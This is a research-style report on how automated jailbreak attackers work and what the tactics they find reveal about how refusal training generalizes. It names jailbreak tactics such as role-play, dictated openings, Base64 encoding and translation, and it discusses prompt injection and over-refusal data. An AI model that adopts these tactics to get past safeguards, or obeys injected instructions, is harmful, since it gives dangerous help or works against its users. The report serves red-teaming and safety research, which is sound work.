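# What the Tactics Found by Automated Attackers Reveal About How Safety Training Generalizes

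## Safety training, jailbreaks and automated attackers

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Its developer first trains it on a vast body of text, a stage called pretraining, in which it learns languages, facts and skills, including some that can be used to do harm. Further training teaches it to follow instructions. The stages that teach it to decline harmful requests or handle them safely are called safety training. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user harmful help despite this training.

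People found the early jailbreaks by hand and shared them on social media. Developers and researchers now also use other models or search programs to look for them. Many of the prompts these automated attackers write use a readable tactic, a reusable move such as giving the model a role to play or claiming an innocent purpose. The same few tactics recur, which may be evidence of what safety training taught the model and how far that training generalizes.

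### How a model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer pairs harmful requests with well-written refusals and trains the model to produce similar answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The scorer is often a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, an approach called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Constitutional AI, a variant from Anthropic, replaces many of those human choices with an AI's judgments under written principles. Developers usually combine supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *GPT-Red*, a paper from OpenAI (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes the first as giving the model a prior towards good behaviour and the second as strengthening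 that behaviour on malicious prompts.

In RLHF and Constitutional AI, the written rules shape only the labels, so the model has to infer the rules from cases without learning their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a way to teach the rules directly to models that write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The developer starts with a model trained only to be helpful, puts the relevant part of the written safety policy in front of each risky prompt, and records the model's reasoning and answer. The developer then deletes the policy text from these records and fine-tunes the model on them, which teaches it to recall the policy and reason from it without being shown it. Reinforcement learning follows, using a scorer that has access to the policy. OpenAI did not release its training data, but *STAR-1* (2025) set out an open version of the method, with a written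 policy for each of eight categories of harm.

Developers must also decide what to reward. Under the older practice, models were trained to comply with requests that looked innocent and refuse those that looked malicious. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrated the weakness of this with two prompts to OpenAI's model o3. Both asked for the same technical details about setting off pyrotechnics, but one read like an engineering exercise and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. Their alternative rewards the answer by multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a safe but useless one gets little, so the model does best by giving whatever general help the policy permits. OpenAI built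 this into GPT-5. When Yuan and colleagues compared two otherwise matched models, the new reward made answers safer on requests with both innocent and harmful uses and left safety about the same on openly malicious ones. The o3 pair is a single hand-picked example, but it shows that refusal can depend on how a request sounds even when the danger lies in the information requested.

### Four questions about generalization

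A trained model generalizes when it behaves well on inputs that its training did not include. For refusal, that covers four questions:

- Does refusal carry over to new wordings of a request the model already declines?
- Does it carry over to new tactics, so that a model hardened against role-play also resists a false claim of purpose?
- Does it carry over to new kinds of harm?
- Does it carry over to new attackers, human or machine, that search in a different way?

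Safety training can generalize to new wordings of one tactic without generalizing to other tactics. A developer could train a model on role-play prompts until no rewording of them succeeds, and find that prompts claiming a legitimate purpose for a harmful request work as well as before. The model's average robustness would go up, and anyone who tested it only with new role-play prompts would think the problem was solved.

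The conclusions a test supports depend on what its designers kept out of training. A model's good score on new attacks from an attacker it was trained against is weak evidence that it will resist an unfamiliar attacker. When Wallace and colleagues measured how well GPT-5.6 resists hidden instructions, they separately held out the strongest attacks from the attacker used in training, whole datasets, all agentic coding tasks (programming tasks in which the model runs tools itself) and a collection of attacks written by people.

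### Target, attacker and judge

Most experiments have three parts: an attacker, a target and a judge. In *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker receives a description of a forbidden behaviour and writes a prompt. The target, a safety-trained model, answers the prompt, and the judge, another language model, scores the answer from 0 to 100 against a written rubric. The score is the reward used to train the attacker, while the target and judge stay fixed. Burzyński and colleagues count an attempt as a success only if it scores 100, and they give no credit for merely getting the target not to refuse.

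The usual summary is the attack success rate, which can mean either the share of single attempts that succeed or the share of harmful goals on which at least one of several attempts succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) relate the two in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*: if attempts are independent and each has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*.

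If a tactic works 4% of the time, the chance that 25 attempts all fail is 0.96^25, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. A paper could correctly report either 4% or 64% for the same tactic against the same model.

Real attempts rarely have the same chance of success on every goal. Suppose an attacker always succeeds on 4 goals out of 100 and never on the other 96. Its success rate is 4% with one attempt per goal and still 4% with 25, because the extra attempts on the other 96 goals all fail. In *David vs. Goliath* (2026), a study in which one AI agent tries to jailbreak another, the untrained attacker succeeded on 1.7% of attempts and on 15.0% of tasks within ten attempts, close to the 16% that the formula predicts. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 67.0% and 80.4%, whereas the formula predicts almost 100% within ten attempts. The trained attacker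 succeeded reliably on most tasks but failed all ten attempts on about a fifth of them.

Some published comparisons are misleading because they ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a result that gave one method a success rate of 89% and another 31%. The first method had 392 attempts per request and the second had one. They also sent plain harmful requests, with no tactic, to Meta's Llama 2 7B 50 times each, at a setting that makes answers highly variable. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 jailbreak methods had a reported rate of 88% on the same model, though with a somewhat different judge. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the 83% shouldn't be taken as a current figure. Repeating the plain request is still the right control, because a tactic should be credited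 only with the success it adds beyond that.

The judge can distort the results as much as the count can. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers and found only five that developed their own definition of harm. They then ran eight judges over the same 1,040 answers from two older Llama models. Measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. One judge rated Llama 2 as weaker and another rated Llama 3 as weaker, although only the second difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. Part of the problem was that the second judge flagged refusals that mentioned weapons.

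Such errors affect some tactics more than others. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into languages with little training data had a success rate of 96.0% under a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, and 2.7% under one that checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 answers, one target model only translated the request back into English. An attacker trained on the first judge's scores would learn to strongly favor translation.

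### Four kinds of automated attacker

The cheapest attacker is a prompted model, which is given a goal and some instructions and revises its prompt after each refusal. PAIR, a well-known example, ran three parallel lines of revision with up to three rounds each in the set-up that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Some of these attackers are also given tactics to start with. *AutoPI* (2026) describes GOAT as receiving a short list of named jailbreak techniques. The tactics that prompted attackers produce may therefore depend a good deal on what they were given.

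Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate prompts, discards the weak ones, and recombines and mutates the rest. Nguyen and colleagues ran one such program, AutoDAN, for 100 rounds of 256 candidates, carrying over the best twelve from each round. More recent work evolves the strategy as well as the wording. *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) describes a system built at Microsoft in which a coding agent repeatedly edits a program that generates attacks, and a fixed test scores each version. On target models not used in the search, the system's average success rate was 17.0 percentage points higher than the best competing method's.

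Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so what it learns from one attempt carries into the next. But a well-trained target refuses nearly everything at first, so every prompt earns zero reward and the attacker has nothing to learn from. To get around this, Burzyński and colleagues first weakened the target's refusals with a small add-on to its weights, which they then phased out in steps. Their attackers ended with average success rates between 26% and 61% per attempt against gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on four behaviours that an attacker without reinforcement learning had failed to elicit with thousands of prompts.

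In another experiment, which bears on whether refusal carries over to new kinds of harm, they trained attackers on eight harmful topics and tested them on 39 others. Against Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, success on the unseen topics averaged 44% with their own method and 60% with an older one. What the attackers had learned about getting past refusals did not depend on the eight training topics. However, all 47 topics concerned weapons, explosives or illicit drugs, so the experiment shows transfer only to neighbouring harms and does not test fraud or harassment.

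In self-play, the attacker and its target train together. GPT-Red, the attacker that Wallace and colleagues trained, earned reward for breaking a varied group of defending models, while those models earned reward for resisting and finishing their original tasks. As the defenders closed one gap, the attacker had to find another. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) trains the judge as well as the attacker and defender. Wallace and colleagues report that attackers trained without a learning opponent did worse against unfamiliar targets and were more prone to mode collapse, in which an attacker narrows to one or a few tactics that already earn reward.

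The large family of attacks that includes greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) is outside the scope of this report. GCG uses the target model's internal calculations to choose a string of characters that makes refusal less likely when added to a request. These strings expose a real weakness, but they are mostly gibberish and contain no role, premise or argument that a reader could recognize as a tactic.

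### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm lies in what the model tells them. A prompt injection usually targets the user instead, with a third party hiding an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for the user. Wallace and colleagues also count chat messages that try to override a developer's instructions as prompt injections.

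Jailbreaks and prompt injections call for different judgments. To resist a jailbreak, a model has to recognize that an answer would be dangerous. The instruction in a prompt injection may be ordinary, such as sending a document to an address, and wrong to follow only because of who gave it. A model with excellent judgment about dangerous chemistry could therefore still obey an instruction planted in an email. To address this, developers train models on an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer above the user and both above any text the model merely reads.

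Some of the largest recent experiments are about prompt injection. GPT-Red trained on both jailbreaks and prompt injections, but OpenAI used its prompt injections to harden GPT-5.6, and the main reported gains are against prompt injection. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes another attacker, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to probe the browsing agent in ChatGPT Atlas. These results make it plausible that a similar method would work for refusals, but that needs a separate test.

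### Two hypotheses from 2023

Most explanations of why jailbreaks work go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two ways safety training can fail.

They called the first competing objectives. A model's training pushes it to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against one another. Suppose a user asks the model to open its answer with a phrase of cheerful agreement. The instruction looks harmless, so training favours following it, and text that opens with agreement rarely turns into a refusal. (A later account, shallow alignment, holds that safety training changes mainly the first few words of an answer.)

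The second is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers a much wider range of inputs than safety training, so a model can understand kinds of input on which it was never trained to refuse. The main example was Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, but its safety training probably contained no harmful requests written that way.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 jailbreak methods, including a control that sent each request unchanged, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' own safety testing, then tried the three best methods on 317 more that they had not looked at. They labelled the answers by hand and counted any on-topic answer as a success, even if it was inaccurate. The unchanged requests succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4 and never on Claude.

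| Method, on the 32 requests | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
| Same method with a neutral greeting | 6% | 0% |
| Rules against the usual phrases of refusal | 25% | 16% |
| Same rules, inverted | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Best single combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| Any of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

The paired rows are the best evidence for competing objectives, since each pair keeps the format and changes the part that is supposed to matter. The counts are small, though, and 22% against 6% is seven requests against two. For mismatched generalization, the most useful comparison is with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Base64 succeeded on it only 3% of the time, mostly because the model could not understand the input, so the weakness appeared along with the ability to read Base64. The bottom row gives the attacker 28 chances per request, so it does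 not show how well any one method works. The combinations also worked on the 317 new requests, where the best of them reached 93% on GPT-4 and 89% on Claude.

Claude v1.3 refused every harmful request framed as role-play. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to resist this tactic, but other tactics still worked. As a side effect of the training, Claude refused even a harmless request framed as role-play.

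None of this proves that either mechanism was at work inside the models. Wei and colleagues had no access to the weights or training data and described their confirmation as indirect. Their strongest attacks combined both ideas, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the attacks' success. Researchers also use the categories loosely. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) classifies a claimed educational purpose under competing objectives, but then treats the success of a combined attack that includes an educational framing as support for mismatched generalization.

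The models date from the spring of 2023 and have long been superseded, so the percentages no longer describe current models. Wei and colleagues warned that later models would learn to read more ciphers, such as the letter-substitution code ROT13, which would give attackers more openings. But OpenAI's account of deliberative alignment includes one case in which its model o1 received a harmful request in ROT13, decoded it in its reasoning, consulted the policy and refused. Jailbreaks still sometimes work on newer models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counted an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges agreed. For the two families of attack used on all three models, the success rates per attempt were 2.72% for Fable 5, 5.76% for Opus 4.8 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

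The two hypotheses imply different fixes. If a tactic works because safety training never covered inputs of its kind, adding such inputs should close that gap, though possibly no other. Claude v1.3's handling of role-play seemed roughly to fit this pattern. Wei and colleagues did not expect larger models to fix failures caused by a conflict between helpfulness and safety, because they attribute that conflict to what the training optimizes.

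## How an automated attacker settles on a tactic

The tactic an automated attacker uses most may point to a real weakness in the target, but it may also be a by-product of the attacker's training. Most training methods reward an attacker for repeating whatever already works. Before interpreting the tactics that recur, we need to know how much repetition this training produces on its own.

### What the reward favours

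Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, wrote the attacker's goal as a formula. Their attacker, which they call an investigator, receives a text *y* that the target should produce and writes a prompt *x* to bring it about. Training maximizes

E[log *p*(*y* | *x*)] + β₁*H* − β₂*C*

Here *p*(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the target answers *x* with exactly *y*, and E is the average over many prompts. *H* is the entropy of the attacker's prompts, a measure of how widely they vary. *C* measures how improbable the prompts are as text under the target model. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and naturalness count.

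On its own, the elicitation reward (the part with the logarithm) gives the attacker no reason to keep more than one tactic. If *y* is "over the lazy dog", the attacker can tell the target to repeat those words, or it can supply the start of the familiar sentence and let the target finish it. Both work, but the reward is higher for whichever works slightly more reliably. The entropy term rewards the attacker for keeping both. However, it measures variety in prompts rather than tactics, so the attacker can also increase it by rewording a single tactic.

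The penalty for unnatural text rules out the kind of gibberish that GCG produces. It is therefore part of the reason that attackers trained this way find readable tactics such as instructions, stories and personas.

A short calculation shows that a perfectly trained attacker would write each prompt *x* with probability proportional to *p*(*y* | *x*)^(1/β₁) × *p*(*x*)^(β₂/β₁), where *p*(*x*) is the probability of the prompt as ordinary text. When β₁ and β₂ are both 1, this is Bayes' rule, and the attacker samples prompts according to how likely each was to have come before the answer *y*. It can then favor a common kind of prompt that works moderately well over an unusual one that works better.

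For jailbreaks, Li and colleagues set *y* to an agreeable opening sentence for the forbidden answer and added a judge's score to check that the rest was harmful. That reward directly favours tactics that specify the target's first words.

### From repetition to other tactics

Li and colleagues collected ordinary prompts and the target's answers, then trained the attacker to generate the prompt from the answer. Next, they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, to make the attacker favour prompts that raised *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that the target produces the wanted text *y* given the prompt *x*. Some of these runs ended in mode collapse, with the attacker mostly telling the target to repeat the wanted text. To avoid this, the researchers ran further rounds, each from the same starting attacker, and lowered each prompt's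 reward according to how likely the attackers from earlier rounds were to write it.

The first test used passages of web text, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. DPO improved the average elicitation score from −1.229 to −0.922 (closer to zero is better) and cut entropy from 0.897 to 0.400. With repetition penalized, the attacker put a table of related facts before the passage in the next round, and in the round after that it wrote text that led naturally into the passage. The score fell to −1.406, then recovered to −1.255 and, in round four, to −1.015. Entropy over the same three rounds was 2.578, 1.662 and 1.088. By round four, the attacker had found tactics nearly as effective as the original one, which had crowded them out.

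The method gave a similar pattern on 50 harmful requests:

| Stage of training | Success rate | Entropy | Tactic in the published example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-to-prompt training only | 42% | 0.333 | Persona free of rules |
| Round 1 (DPO) | 98% | 0.299 | Villainous persona and a dictated opening |
| Round 2 | 88% | 0.287 | Obedient persona, with warnings forbidden |
| Round 3 | 80% | 0.394 | Request for one short example in a fixed format |
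| Round 4 | 86% | 0.551 | Request for a sample of bad advice with a dictated opening |
| All four rounds pooled | 98% | 2.079 | |

These rates are for the most promising of 25 prompts per request, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge produced some false positives. Even so, someone who saw only round 1 would not know that a request for a short example in a fixed format also worked on most of the list. Each round was narrow, and nearly all the variety came from pooling the rounds.

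In a related test, the penalty raised entropy by forcing the attacker to find new wording for the same tactic. The attacker had to make the target produce exact harmful sentences. Entropy rose from 0.107 in round 1 to 1.697 in round 4, and success stayed above 95%, but the published example from every round still told the target to reproduce the sentence.

The penalty also worked poorly when the previous round's attacker had collapsed too far. A very narrow attacker gives high probability to only a few exact prompts, so a penalty based on it barely affects close variants. Li and colleagues avoided this by basing the penalty on an early, more varied version of each round's attacker. After too many DPO iterations, the attacker also began to write gibberish, probably because the prompts it was learning from had become so alike.

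### Why frequency exaggerates success

For illustration, suppose that role-play succeeds in 60% of attempts, a claimed purpose in 50% and translation in 20%. An attacker that simply maximizes reward ends up using only role-play, because using either of the other tactics would lower its average reward.

With an entropy bonus, the attacker uses each tactic with probability proportional to exp(*r*/0.1), where *r* is the tactic's success rate. The weights are e^6 (about 403) for role-play, e^5 (about 148) for claimed purposes and e^2 (about 7) for translation. Role-play makes up about 72% of the prompts, claimed purposes 27% and translation 1%.

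Role-play is 1.2 times as successful as a claimed purpose but appears 2.7 times as often. It is three times as successful as translation but appears 55 times as often. Treating these frequencies as a guide to the target's weaknesses would greatly exaggerate the advantage of role-play. Translation works on one attempt in five, yet a sample of 100 prompts would contain no example of it about 26% of the time. A tactic's absence from an attacker's output is therefore weak evidence that the target resists it.

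Average success rates also don't show which requests a tactic works on. If translation succeeded only on requests where role-play fails, the two tactics together would cover 80% of requests. Li and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they trained attackers to make a model endorse common misconceptions. Pooling the prompts from three rounds raised the success rate from about 85% to 93%, but also tripled the number of attempts, from 25 to 75.

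The tactic an attacker settles on also depends on which tactics it used before training. Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which multiplies each tactic's weight by how often that model used it. If the starting model wrote claimed purposes four times as often as role-play, claimed purposes would end up about 1.5 times as common as role-play, despite working less often. Training can't reward a tactic that the starting model never tries.

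*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (2026) describes RAILS, a search that starts from random noise and so has no stylistic habits. The strings it found still fell into six recurring strategies, including role-play and attempts to override instructions, which suggests that these tactics don't depend entirely on an attacker's stylistic preferences. But the strings are fragmentary, so classifying a few stray words as role-play takes some interpretation.

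Training an attacker to succeed may not make its attacks more varied. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family to attack other models. Its average success rate on the kinds of goal used in training rose from 33.9% to 85%, but its successful attacks were slightly less varied than those of the untrained model. Much of the variety came from the instructions given to the attacker, each of which suggested a way to disguise the request that the attacker tended to use. Training on a single goal produced simpler attacks that more often exploited flaws in the scoring. An extra reward for variety sometimes improved both success and variety, but it made training unstable, and some runs collapsed.

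### Training against a target that learns

An attacker with a fixed target never has to abandon a tactic that works. If the target also learns, as in GPT-Red's self-play, each successful tactic should gradually stop working. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with Self-RedTeam, a system in which one model plays both attacker and defender.

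Each game starts with a harmful or harmless seed request, and the same model plays both attacker and defender. As attacker, it reasons in private and rewrites the seed to make a harmful request look more innocent or a harmless one look more suspicious. As defender, it receives only the rewritten prompt, reasons in private, and answers. A judge model then classifies whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful, and whether the defender refused.

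The defender earns reward for safe answers, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones, and the attacker earns the opposite reward. Without harmless seed prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker earns extra reward if the judge puts its rewritten prompt in the same category (harmful or harmless) as the seed, which discourages it from swapping a difficult request for an easier one.

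Liu, Jiang and colleagues also prove that if an idealized version of the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe by the reward model's standard. The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores zero and an unsafe answer scores below zero. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would gain by switching to it, and the defender would then gain by refusing, so the game would not be at equilibrium. Real training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium, and the trained defenders still fail on many prompts.

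The researchers sampled about 250 late-training prompts from each of two attackers, one trained through self-play and the other against a fixed target. GPT-4o assigned each prompt one main tactic from a list of 35. It classified 214 of the fixed-target attacker's 248 prompts (86.3%) as placing the request inside a detailed narrative. The next most common tactic, implying the harm without stating it, accounted for 4.0%.

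The self-play attacker varied its tactics more than the fixed-target attacker. It toned down the request with subtler phrasing in 29.8% of prompts, used a detailed narrative in 27.6%, implied the harm in 24.4%, gave the request a moral justification in 10.7% and used coded language in 6.7%. The entropy of its tactics was 2.20 bits, compared with 0.90 for the fixed-target attacker. Those entropies are equivalent to using 4.6 and 1.9 equally common tactics, respectively (2 raised to the entropy).

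This is good evidence that a fixed target makes collapse more likely, but self-play was still far from full coverage, with three of the 35 tactics making up 82% of its prompts. The gap was also smaller on harmless seeds, where the entropies were 2.29 and 1.71. Some of the fixed-target attacker's high success rate came from changing the request, since only about 60% of its rewrites kept the seed's category and it repeatedly turned to disinformation campaigns regardless of the seed.

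The defenders improved as well. For Qwen2.5 14B, the largest model in the study, the researchers compared self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also trained on ordinary conversations to preserve the quality of their answers.

| Test of Qwen2.5 14B | Before | Fixed attacks | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, WildJailbreak adversarial prompts | 74.2% | 50.5% | 37.2% |
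| Harmful answers, HarmBench adversarial prompts | 13.1% | 8.4% | 6.4% |
| Harmful answers, jailbreaks people shared online | 21.7% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | 99.2% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

Self-play had a clear advantage on WildJailbreak, the collection that also supplied the seeds. On jailbreaks written by people, it did no better than training on fixed attacks, and the same was true of the other three models that had kept their original safety training. Leaving out the conversation training gave self-play an advantage on the human-written jailbreaks for all three Qwen models, but the models' general answers got much worse.

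Liu, Jiang and colleagues also attacked the defenders with methods that adapt to each refusal. For the 14B model, PAIR's success rate fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads an attack over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. Self-RedTeam's games last a single turn, so the defender was never trained against gradual escalation.

Over-refusal depended heavily on the private reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 98.4% of the harmless but suspicious-looking prompts. After self-play without private reasoning it answered 52.8%, and with the full method 93.6%. Using one model for both roles also meant that Llama's safety training carried over into the attacker role, where it refused to write roughly a quarter of the prompts.

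### When varied wording hides one tactic

Self-RedTeam had to sort prompts by tactic because the usual measures of diversity can miss repetition. Those measures convert each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the distances between embeddings. *CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what these distances capture. It used a model to write prompts that combined 50 harmful requests with tactics from two published lists, then compared the prompts using two embedding models.

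Prompts that shared both a request and a tactic had an average similarity of about 0.7, where 1 means identical. Changing only the tactic lowered this by 0.07 to 0.13, while changing only the request lowered it by 0.28 to 0.37. The measure mostly reflects differences between requests, so an attacker that puts hundreds of requests into one template will look diverse.

To correct for this, Song and colleagues removed from each embedding the information that a linear model could use to identify the request. The diversity score of one existing attacker, ADV-LLM, then dropped from 0.305 to 0.004 across a standard set of requests, which means that almost all its apparent variety came from the requests it had been given.

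CoFiBreak, the attacker built by Song and colleagues, writes multi-turn conversations and earns two rewards for variety. One goes to attacks whose tactics are rare among other attempts at the same request, judged against a list of seven broad tactics. The other goes to attacks whose embeddings are far apart after the correction, so that the attacker can't satisfy the first reward by reusing one persona or format. Only attacks that work reasonably well can earn either reward. When they removed that condition in a small test on 30 requests, diversity rose from 0.259 to 0.321, but success per attempt fell from 66.7% to 41.3% because the attacker had learned to produce more varied attacks that failed.

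CoFiBreak used a wider range of tactics than SEMA, a similar attacker that earns reward only for success. The comparison used a separate list of 397 fine-grained tactics and an equal number of successful attacks from each attacker. CoFiBreak's attacks contained 1.9 times as many distinct tactics as SEMA's against GPT-5-mini, 1.6 times as many against Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.0 times as many against Gemini 3.1 Pro. A language model assigned the labels. Many of the 397 tactics are similar, so these figures reflect small variations as well as different ideas.

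The successful tactics also differed between targets. Fictional settings were the most common against GPT-5-mini, while requests for step-by-step instructions were the most common against Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because Song and colleagues trained the attacker only against Llama 3.1 8B and sent the same conversations to every model, these differences must come from the targets or from how the judge scored their answers. An attacker that had learned to use only fictional settings would have missed the most common successful tactic against Claude.

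### Sampling in proportion to reward

Another way to prevent collapse is to train the attacker as a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each output with probability proportional to its reward instead of maximizing reward. In the invented example, if each tactic had the same number of possible prompts, role-play would make up 46% of the output, claimed purposes would make up 38%, and translation would make up 15% instead of disappearing.

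The usual training method has to estimate the total reward of all possible prompts, which is very hard for text, and errors in that estimate can still cause collapse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing prompts in pairs. If one prompt has a reward of 0.6 and another 0.2, training pushes the attacker to write the first three times as often as the second, and the unknown total cancels out. The method ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, since small differences may be noise from the judge.

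An attacker can succeed often with only a narrow range of prompts. Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 prompts from each attacker and grouped the successful ones by similarity. An attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, succeeded 91.7% of the time, but its successful prompts formed only about 3 groups. Those from an ordinary GFlowNet formed about 18, and those from Stable-GFlowNet, which succeeded 92.6% of the time, formed 134.

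The 134 groups do not correspond to 134 distinct tactics, however. Kwon and colleagues formed the groups from embeddings, and their attackers chose both what to ask about and how to ask it. Song and colleagues' argument implies that many of the groups probably differ mainly in subject. Proportional sampling also applies to individual prompts rather than to tactics, so a tactic with many possible wordings will take a larger share than an equally successful one with few.

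Without the penalty for unnatural text, both the ordinary and the pairwise versions drifted into gibberish and found no successful attacks. The judge gave gibberish scores of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, below the 0.5 needed for success but high enough to steer the attacker toward it. When the penalty kept the attacker close to a reference model's usual text, the two versions found 14 and 20 groups. The numbers rose to 67 and 108 when Kwon and colleagues rejected only prompts whose least likely words were too improbable. A strict definition of natural text can therefore hide tactics that the target is vulnerable to.

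Kwon and colleagues also trained copies of the target, a small Qwen model, to refuse each attacker's prompts. The copy trained on the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts still gave harmful answers to 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, while the copy trained on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts gave harmful answers to only 0.03% of the ordinary GFlowNet's. Training on the broader set of attacks seems to have given broader protection, although training a model to give a single stock refusal can also make it refuse too readily, which would lower both figures.

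### Choosing the tactic before writing the prompt

Some attackers separate the choice of tactic from the search for effective wording. *Auto-RT*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses reinforcement learning to explore strategies instead of individual prompts. *STAR*, by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), looks for new strategies in activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. It uses the activations of the attacker's own strategy-writing model, so it needs no access to the target's internals.

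STAR starts with a set of known tactics, each described in several ways. For each tactic, it learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that makes the strategy-writing model describe that tactic when added to its activations. Principal component analysis then finds the main directions in which these vectors differ. STAR mixes those directions at random and adds the result to the model's activations as the model generates a jailbreak strategy. A separate model, trained by reinforcement learning, turns the strategy and a harmful request into a prompt.

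In this arrangement, reward affects how well the attacker carries out a tactic but not which tactic it receives. A strategy that works 20% of the time can therefore keep appearing even if another works 60%. Liu, Li and colleagues report higher success rates and more varied strategies than four earlier methods, including PAIR. The variety is still limited because every new vector mixes directions taken from the starting tactics. If those tactics leave out a whole kind of attack, random mixing may never produce it.

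## What the catalogues of discovered tactics contain

STAR starts from a list of known tactics, so its results depend on who drew up that list and how. The claim that automated attackers keep finding the same few tactics also depends on a judgment, because a person or a model must decide which of the attackers' prompts count as the same tactic.

### Three ways to sort attacks

The simplest way to catalogue tactics is to write a list of them first and have a model label each attack from it. This makes attackers easy to compare. But a fixed list can't reveal a tactic missing from it, because the model has to choose the nearest label or none.

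Clustering groups attacks whose embeddings lie close together, without needing a list of tactics, but the groups may reflect subject or wording rather than tactic. When Liu, Jiang and colleagues mapped the embeddings of their two attackers' prompts, the patterns they identified were largely subjects. For the fixed-target attacker, these were disinformation and social media campaigns, while for the self-play attacker they ranged from nuclear weapons to offensive stereotypes.

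Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, measured how much clustering misses. They created PIAtlas, which classifies prompt injections by how the text is built, and used it to label 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks. They then clustered the same templates without the labels and scored how well the clusters matched the labels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clusters based on ordinary embeddings scored 0.36, which was worse than the 0.40 from grouping the templates by benchmark.

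An embedding model instructed to represent how a prompt is built did better, at 0.51. Even then, templates that used exactly the same techniques but came from different benchmarks landed in the same cluster only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for random pairs. Each benchmark has its own writing style, and the clusters largely reflected those styles.

The third way is to break each attack into reusable components. A model names the components as it goes, so the catalogue can include tactics that nobody listed in advance, and one attack can have several. The catalogue depends on the names the model generates, and it may list the same tactic under two names. It can also miss how components work together. If a persona succeeds only when the prompt also dictates how the answer begins, the catalogue will list both tactics but not show that the persona depends on the dictated opening.

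### Tactics mined from real conversations

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) combined all three methods. The researchers took the single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. They sent the prompts to a lightly safety-trained model and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew harmful answers.

The researchers read about 200 of these prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then reduced each prompt in the full set to its plain request and listed the tactics that disguised it. It could use the 35 definitions or propose new ones, and it had to quote the words that showed each tactic. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics, about six per prompt. Because GPT-4 often gave the same idea different names, the researchers clustered the definitions instead of the names, which left 5,688 groups.

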